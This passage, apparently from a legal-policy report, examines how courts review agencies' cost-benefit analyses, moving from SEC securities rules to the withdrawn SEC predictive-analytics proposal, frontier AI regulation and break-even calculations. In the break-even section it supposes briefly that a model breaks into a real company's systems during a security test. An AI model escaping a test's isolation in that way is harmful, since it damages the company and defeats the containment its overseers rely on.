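Less than two months later, the D.C. Circuit upheld an SEC rule that rested largely on economic theory. Most stock exchanges charge traders a fee for accepting a posted offer and give most of it as a rebate to the traders who posted the offers. In 2024 the SEC cut the maximum fee from 0.3 cents to 0.1 cents a share for stocks priced at $1 or more. The exchanges objected that the SEC had relied on conjecture about how traders would respond.

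The SEC's prediction is simple to follow with its estimate that exchanges keep about 0.02 cents a share:

| Cents per share | Old cap | New cap |
|---|---|---|
| Fee paid by the buyer | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rebate paid to the seller | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Kept by the exchange | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A seller who loses 0.20 cents of rebate can ask 0.20 cents more. The buyer pays that higher price but saves the same amount on the fee, so the total cost of trading hardly changes, while the posted price moves closer to the true one. The SEC also cited recent data consistent with this.

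That was enough for the D.C. Circuit in *Cboe Global Markets, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025). Judge Bradley Garcia wrote that an agency may base its findings on basic economic theory if it applies the theory reasonably. The SEC had also worried that brokers might send orders wherever rebates were highest, at their clients' expense, but it gave no real-world examples. The court did not require any, because the agency could rely on "informed conjecture" drawn from its experience and comments.

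Garcia also cited *Business Roundtable* in the SEC's favor. The 2011 opinion had required the agency to make "tough choices", language that critics attacked as too demanding. The SEC made such a choice when it settled on an uncertain estimate of 0.02 cents, and the court held that this was not arbitrary.

In 2019 the SEC planned a two-year experiment with different fee caps to get better evidence. The D.C. Circuit set the plan aside in 2020, holding that the SEC had no authority to adopt a one-off rule merely to find out whether a problem deserved regulation. An agency that lacks data therefore cannot always run an experiment to get them.

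### What an agency now has to show

Together, these decisions allow an agency to leave a benefit unquantified if it explains why it cannot measure the benefit and why it expects the benefit to occur. The agency must respond to specific proposals for measuring the benefit, and its assumptions about costs must be consistent with its assumptions about benefits. Where existing data support a rough estimate, the safest course is to give one and state its limits.

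The two courts differ most over proof that a problem exists. The Fifth Circuit wanted evidence that improper buybacks were a genuine problem, while the D.C. Circuit accepted a plausible conflict of interest among brokers. Some of that difference comes from the facts, since improper buybacks were the main reason for the buyback rule and brokers' conflicts were a secondary reason for the fee cap. The SEC had to lower the cap anyway because it was also allowing stock prices to move in smaller steps. But an agency would find the Fifth Circuit's reasoning harder to satisfy if the harm were new or rare.

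Federal securities law lets challengers sue in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where they are based. A national business association can therefore file in the Fifth Circuit by joining with a Texas group. Because challengers can often choose between the two courts, an agency that wants its rule to survive has to prepare for the stricter one.

### Whether financial rules can be priced

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), the Harvard law professor John Coates argued in detail against demanding precise figures. He examined six sets of rules, including the mutual fund governance rule that the SEC lost in court in 2005, international capital requirements for banks, and the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit. He concluded that analysts could only "guesstimate" the rules' net effects. The data were poor, a rule's effects were hard to isolate,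 and some estimates depended on disputed models of the whole economy. Markets also change as people adapt to a rule, which makes past data a weak guide.

Bank capital requirements show how hard benefits can be to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that a financial crisis costs $5 trillion. If a rule lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.1 percentage points, its expected benefit is $5 billion a year. If it lowers the chance by 0.5 points, the benefit is $25 billion. A rule that costs $10 billion a year would pass a cost-benefit test only under the second assumption, and crises are too rare for past data to settle which assumption is right.

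Coates objected to judges enforcing quantification because he expected agencies to hide their judgments in the numbers. He did not object to agencies thinking systematically about costs and benefits. Kraus and Raso add that strict procedures designed for executive agencies do not suit multi-member commissions.

Masur and Posner, by contrast, want courts to require an adequate cost-benefit analysis. In a comment to the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, Ellig argued that benefit-cost analysis is no harder for economic rules than for other kinds. He advised agencies to put money values on what they can, explain the uncertainty, and give reasons for leaving out anything significant. His advice is sensible and close to what the SEC's own guidance requires, but it does not resolve Coates's point about rules meant to prevent financial crises, where most of the benefit may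 be impossible to measure reliably.

### Whether better analyses survive in court

*Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether careful analysis protects a rule in court. It covers 126 economically significant rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013 and later finalized. Trained evaluators had scored each proposed rule's analysis from 0 to 20 and recorded whether the agency explained how the analysis affected its decisions. Courts later invalidated at least part of 23 rules.

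Across all 126 rules, the quality of the analysis had no statistically significant relationship with the outcome in court. But among the 53 rules where the agency had explained how it used the analysis, each additional point of quality was associated with a 3.7 percentage-point lower chance that a court would overturn part of the rule. Explaining how the analysis was used seemed to increase the risk only when the analysis was very poor, scoring five or less. This fits the experience of the SEC, which had based its case for proxy access on a cost-benefit conclusion and then had to defend it.

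The result is only suggestive. With only 23 overturned rules and about 20 control variables, a few cases could change the estimates. Courts struck down some of those rules for reasons unrelated to economics. Better-run agencies may simply produce both better analyses and stronger rules. The sample covered only rules that OIRA had reviewed, so it left out the SEC's.

Carrigan and colleagues also describe an earlier review by Reeve Bull and Ellig of major appeals court cases on agencies' economic analyses. Courts rejected the challenge in 57 percent of the cases. When they struck down part of a decision, they suggested slightly more often that the agency had regulated too little than that it had regulated too much. So judicial review of these analyses does not always favor less regulation, although the SEC's defeats might suggest that it does.

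### White House review and EPA's change

In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the SEC, to submit their significant rules to the White House for review by OIRA, with an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Better Markets (2025) warns that making all agencies quantify every cost and benefit would cause "regulatory paralysis", because companies can produce precise-looking compliance costs while many benefits have no reliable price. Executive Order 12866, which governs OIRA review, does not require agencies to quantify everything, and a rule's opponents still need a statute or arbitrary and capricious review to challenge the analysis in court.

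For many years the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It stopped doing so in a January 2026 rule on emissions from new gas turbines. EPA argued that the estimates were too uncertain and that its earlier figures had seemed more precise than they were. It still estimated emissions and stated the industry's costs in dollars.

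A court that accepted EPA's reasoning would demand less quantification from agencies. An agency could decline to use an established method because the results were uncertain, and a later administration could use the same argument to defend a strict rule whose benefits it had not monetized. But those benefits might then carry little weight against costs stated in dollars.

A court could instead hold that EPA must use credible estimates when it has them, or show why they are no longer credible. Earlier cases would support this stricter requirement. The SEC lost the buyback case because it called effects unquantifiable without addressing the available data. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit rejected fuel economy standards because the government had assigned no dollar value to cuts in carbon emissions, although the range of published estimates did not justify treating that value as zero. EPA would also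 find it hard to argue that these health benefits cannot be measured, because it has measured them for so long.

A judge could also rule against EPA on the narrower ground that it had not adequately explained why it changed its practice. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Cboe* that an agency may change its position but may not disregard its earlier factual findings. Such a ruling would matter most to agencies with a record of published estimates, and much less to one regulating a new harm that nobody has yet estimated in dollars.

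## The precedent in arguments over AI rules, 2023–2026

On July 26, 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on the technology that brokers and investment advisers use with investors. The commissioners voted three to two for the proposal (Powell, 2023). Its opponents made the clearest use so far of *Business Roundtable* against an AI rule.

### What the SEC proposed

A broker paid a commission on each trade earns more when customers trade often. An app that learns which notifications prompt a customer to trade could serve the broker's interest at the customer's expense. In *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), the SEC accepted that such tools can improve access to markets and investors' returns. But it argued that software can spread a conflict of interest to more people, and faster, than was possible before.

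The proposal required a firm to check whether a tool took the firm's interests into account, which the SEC defined as a conflict of interest. The firm then had to decide whether the conflict put its interests ahead of the investor's. If so, the firm had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, and disclosing it to the investor was not enough. Firms also had to test their tools, adopt written policies and keep records.

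The proposal covered any algorithm, model or similar process that predicted or guided investment behavior or outcomes in dealings with investors. This included machine learning and large language models, but the SEC said it also meant to cover "relatively simple technologies". Critics cited spreadsheets and retirement calculators as examples.

### AmFree's use of the 2011 decision

In a letter to the SEC on October 10, 2023, the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce (AmFree) quoted the 2011 opinion on the agency's "unique obligation" to consider economic effects and applied it to the proposal (AmFree, 2023). Other opponents quoted the same passage and predicted that a court would strike the rule down.

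AmFree first complained that the SEC had not quantified the rule's benefits or its indirect costs. This was one of AmFree's weaker arguments. The SEC had said that it lacked the information to estimate some effects, even as ranges. In the 2011 case, by contrast, it had neither estimated the cost of campaigns nor explained why it could not, even though figures were available. Three weeks after AmFree wrote, the Fifth Circuit held in the buyback case that the SEC had no general duty to quantify. The SEC lost that case partly because it had ignored suggested methods of measurement, but AmFree suggested none for the benefits of this rule.

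The complaint about indirect costs was stronger. The SEC had given them less than a page. It acknowledged that firms would have to stop using any AI tools that were too opaque to test, but it did not assess what investors would lose. AmFree added that a message can serve the firm and still be useful to investors, so investors lose something when it is suppressed. Small firms might also give up tools as basic as an online retirement calculator rather than pay for reviews. The rule itself would cause these costs, and the SEC had lost in 2011 partly because it left such costs out.

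AmFree also disputed the SEC's estimate that a firm would need 350 hours a year to evaluate its technology and deal with conflicts. That is less than nine weeks of one employee's time. AmFree said many firms use thousands of tools that the rule would cover, and that the code can change several times a year. Some AI tools would need re-engineering before anyone could explain their output, and a vendor's contract might forbid it.

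The SEC had allowed 100 hours of the work at a firm with complex technology for the initial evaluation. Industry commenters knew of a firm with tens of thousands of tools. If it had 30,000, the estimate would allow 12 seconds for each:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 30,000 tools = 12 seconds

A firm could presumably test similar tools together, so the real figure would be less absurd. But the SEC needed to say how many tools it had assumed, and a court could have faulted it for not doing so without asking for new data.

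AmFree's last main argument, which relied on the annuities case, was that the SEC had to establish, as part of its baseline, how far existing protections solved the problem. Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and the SEC has published a similar account of advisers' duties. The SEC's release had a section on existing regulation, so the dispute was about whether that section went far enough.

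AmFree read the 2011 decision too broadly. It cited the court's remarks on marginal costs, which concerned a single rule, to demand that the SEC total the costs of all its recent rules on conflicts of interest. The Fifth Circuit's 2025 decision on securities lending and short sales would have supported a combined analysis more directly, but it came after AmFree made its argument and applied only to rules that an agency develops and adopts together.

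Besides its economic arguments, AmFree argued in the letter that the rule would violate the First Amendment and that the SEC had no authority to issue it. The SEC relied on a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act headed "Other matters", which was already at issue in another case before the Fifth Circuit. A court could therefore have struck down the rule without considering the economic analysis.

### Better Markets' defense and the withdrawal

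Better Markets (2024) answered the critics in a second letter to the SEC the following March. It argued that Regulation Best Interest left a gap because it covers only recommendations. A leaderboard of popular stocks or a lottery-like reward encourages people to trade without recommending any particular investment. It also argued that disclosure would not fill the gap because retail investors tend not to read disclosures and would struggle to understand one about a machine-learning system.

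As evidence of harm, Better Markets cited Robinhood, a trading app that agreed in January 2024 to pay $7.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts regulators that it had encouraged inexperienced customers to make risky trades. The settlement would have helped the SEC if a court had asked for proof of a genuine problem, as the Fifth Circuit did in the buyback case. But it would also have helped the SEC's opponents, because a state had dealt with the conduct under its existing powers. Better Markets gave no estimate of how much investors were losing.

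Better Markets argued that the rule would not reach ordinary spreadsheets because it covered only tools that shape investment behavior or outcomes in dealings with investors. This argument is hard to reconcile with the SEC's own statement about simple technologies. A narrower definition would have removed much of the cost while still covering the cases Better Markets cared about.

No court considered these arguments. After the change of administration, the SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others, effective June 17, 2025. According to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the agency does not intend to issue final rules on any of them and would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject. The episode shows how opponents use the 2011 decision, but not whether they would have won, because the SEC might have repaired the analysis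 in a final release, as agencies often do after comments.

### Which duties apply to frontier AI

Rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, raise a harder problem of valuation. Their benefit is harm that does not happen, possibly on a very large scale, and much of their cost is slower innovation. They would also probably come from an agency other than the SEC, such as the Commerce Department, and the two have different duties:

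| Duty | SEC | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Consider efficiency, competition and capital formation under the securities laws | Yes | No |
| Give a reasoned explanation that survives arbitrary and capricious review | Yes | Yes, unless a statute exempts the action |
| Send significant rules to OIRA with a cost-benefit analysis | Since 2025 | Yes |

*Business Roundtable* rested largely on the SEC's duty under the securities laws to assess a rule's economic effects. A company suing the Commerce Department could not use those laws to demand a full economic assessment, nor could it sue under the executive order behind OIRA's review. It could still cite the decision as an example of arbitrary reasoning, for instance if the department used one forecast for costs and another for benefits.

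The first obstacle to the most ambitious frontier AI rules is legal authority. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined a system in which developers would need government approval before training or releasing a dangerous model, and concluded that no agency has the power to run one. The Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress for rules of major economic or political significance, and NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, can write voluntary standards but cannot enforce them. Congress would have to pass a new law, which could also specify how much economic analysis to require.

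### How much of an obstacle is cost-benefit review?

The record of federal rulemaking suggests that cost-benefit review alone would rarely stop a frontier AI rule that the president wanted. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6 percent of rules during OIRA's review and that OIRA returned fewer than 1 percent. Most rules pass with thin analysis. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn found that only 37 of 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 quantified at least some costs and some benefits. In court, challengers more often attack an agency's procedure or authority than its economics, and judges usually accept a debatable assumption if the agency gave a reason for it.

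These figures are only moderately reassuring for supporters of AI rules. They leave out rules that agencies never drafted because they expected trouble. Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore put a typical administration's success rate in court at about 70 percent. But by one count, the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90 percent of its cases by July 2019. A new and expensive rule on a powerful industry would also attract better-funded opposition than most rules do.

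Mark and Scher worry more about the work of building a record. Citing *State Farm*, the Supreme Court's car safety case, they say an agency would have to support its tests for dangerous models with evidence, apply them consistently, and give a reasonable basis for finding that a particular model failed. Models and safety techniques may change faster than the agency can do this, so a sound test could become hard to defend within months.

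Mark and Scher also add up the delays. OIRA may take 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final one, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. If the agency wants to collect the same information from ten or more companies, it also needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. They say clearance can take 208 days, but the steps they list total 268 days when the White House budget office's 60-day review is included.

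They propose that Congress exempt these AI rules from OIRA review, the Paperwork Reduction Act and parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. Skipping OIRA would save time but would not by itself protect a rule from arbitrary and capricious review. It might even leave the agency worse prepared, because OIRA's economists would not have checked the rule for mistakes before the industry's lawyers did.

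*ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, which the International Center for Law & Economics submitted to the White House science office in 2025, recommends that the budget office revise Circular A-4, its guide to cost-benefit analysis, so that agencies writing AI rules must assess effects on market entry, competition and America's technological position. Its argument is economic and does not cite *Business Roundtable*.

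Agencies should count slower innovation as a cost of regulation. A rule that delayed a good medical tool, for example, could lead to deaths. But the figures available for AI rules are poor. The center cites an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years. That figure comes largely from companies having to comply with many inconsistent laws, a cost that a single federal AI rule might reduce. If an agency compared a number like this with a verbal description of the disasters a rule might prevent, the comparison would look more precise than it was.

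The center also argues that waiting has an "option value", since regulators who hold off can learn more before they impose costs that are hard to undo. Its template is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, which delayed most safety rules for passengers until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. The argument is sound where mistakes are small enough to learn from. But it also applies to developers deciding whether to release a model, because a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies, whereas an agency can repeal a rule. For option value, the center cites a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about preserving the environment, in which the irreversible step was development. Whether the argument favors delaying an AI rule or delaying a release depends on which would be harder to reverse.

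### Break-even analysis

An agency that cannot estimate how much a rule will reduce a risk can instead calculate how large the reduction would have to be. This is break-even analysis, and for a single kind of disaster it needs one division:

required reduction in risk = cost of the rule ÷ loss from the disaster

In 2018, the law professor Cass Sunstein, another former head of OIRA, discussed a financial rule that would cost $600 million and reduce the risk of a crisis by an unknown amount. He thought the agency should ideally include a break-even analysis, but that a court should not require one, because financial crises do so much damage. The table treats his $600 million as a yearly cost and adds a hypothetical AI rule. All the losses are assumptions except the $20 trillion, which is the cost of the 2008 crisis according to *The Trump Administration Seeks to Paralyze Agencies*, a Better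 Markets report (Hall 2025).

| Rule | Yearly cost | Loss from one disaster | Cut in yearly risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial rule | $600 million | $10 trillion | 0.006 percentage points |
| Financial rule | $600 million | $20 trillion | 0.003 percentage points |
| AI rule | $500 million | $100 billion | 0.5 percentage points |
| AI rule | $500 million | $1 trillion | 0.05 percentage points |

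Cutting the yearly chance of a $100 billion incident by 0.5 percentage points means preventing one such incident every 200 years on average. Whether a rule can do that depends on how likely the incident was to begin with. If the yearly chance is 2 percent, the rule has to prevent a quarter of such incidents to pay for itself. If the chance is 0.3 percent, the rule cannot pay for itself even if it prevents all of them.

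A serious objection to using break-even analysis alone is that an agency can justify anything by assuming a large enough loss. With a loss of $100 trillion, the same AI rule would need to cut the yearly risk by only 0.0005 percentage points, and nobody could show whether it would. The calculation doesn't show whether the disaster is plausible or whether the rule would help, so an agency would still have to give evidence of a way the harm could happen and a reason to think the rule would interrupt it. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning in the buyback case also supports requiring this.

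Comparing alternatives also makes it harder to justify any AI rule by assuming a huge loss. Suppose a stricter version of the rule would cost $2 billion a year instead of $500 million. If the potential loss is $100 billion, the stricter version must reduce its annual probability by a further 1.5 percentage points to justify the extra $1.5 billion. An agency that looked only at total costs and benefits might adopt the stricter version because the loss was frightening, even if the cheaper version provided nearly all the protection. Opponents likewise cannot defeat every AI regulation by assuming trillions of dollars in lost innovation.

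Financial regulators have used this kind of reasoning. Hall quotes the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, which argued in 2012 that reforms "that even modestly reduce the probability or severity of a financial crisis" would bring considerable benefits. But the council was writing four years after a crisis whose losses it could measure, and an AI agency would have no comparable disaster to cite.

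Smaller incidents could still add to an agency's rulemaking record. If a model broke into a real company's systems during a security test, for example, the incident would help the agency show that the risk is not purely theoretical and that developers' precautions can fail. The agency could ask the company what the break-in cost and count how many such failures occur in a given number of tests.

None of this would establish a $100 billion loss. Such a case would be direct evidence for a requirement to isolate models during security tests, but much weaker evidence for a licensing system covering all frontier models.

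### Export controls in 2026

The federal government can also act on AI without writing an ordinary rule, as it did in 2026 when it used export controls on Anthropic's models. The Administrative Procedure Act does not require notice and comment for military or foreign affairs functions, and Mark and Scher expect some AI regulation to qualify. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute for export controls on commercial technology, exempts actions taken under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review as well as from notice and comment.

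A company challenging a control under the 2018 act could argue that the government had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It could not bring the usual arbitrary and capricious claim, so *Business Roundtable* would be of little help, even if the government had estimated the costs badly.
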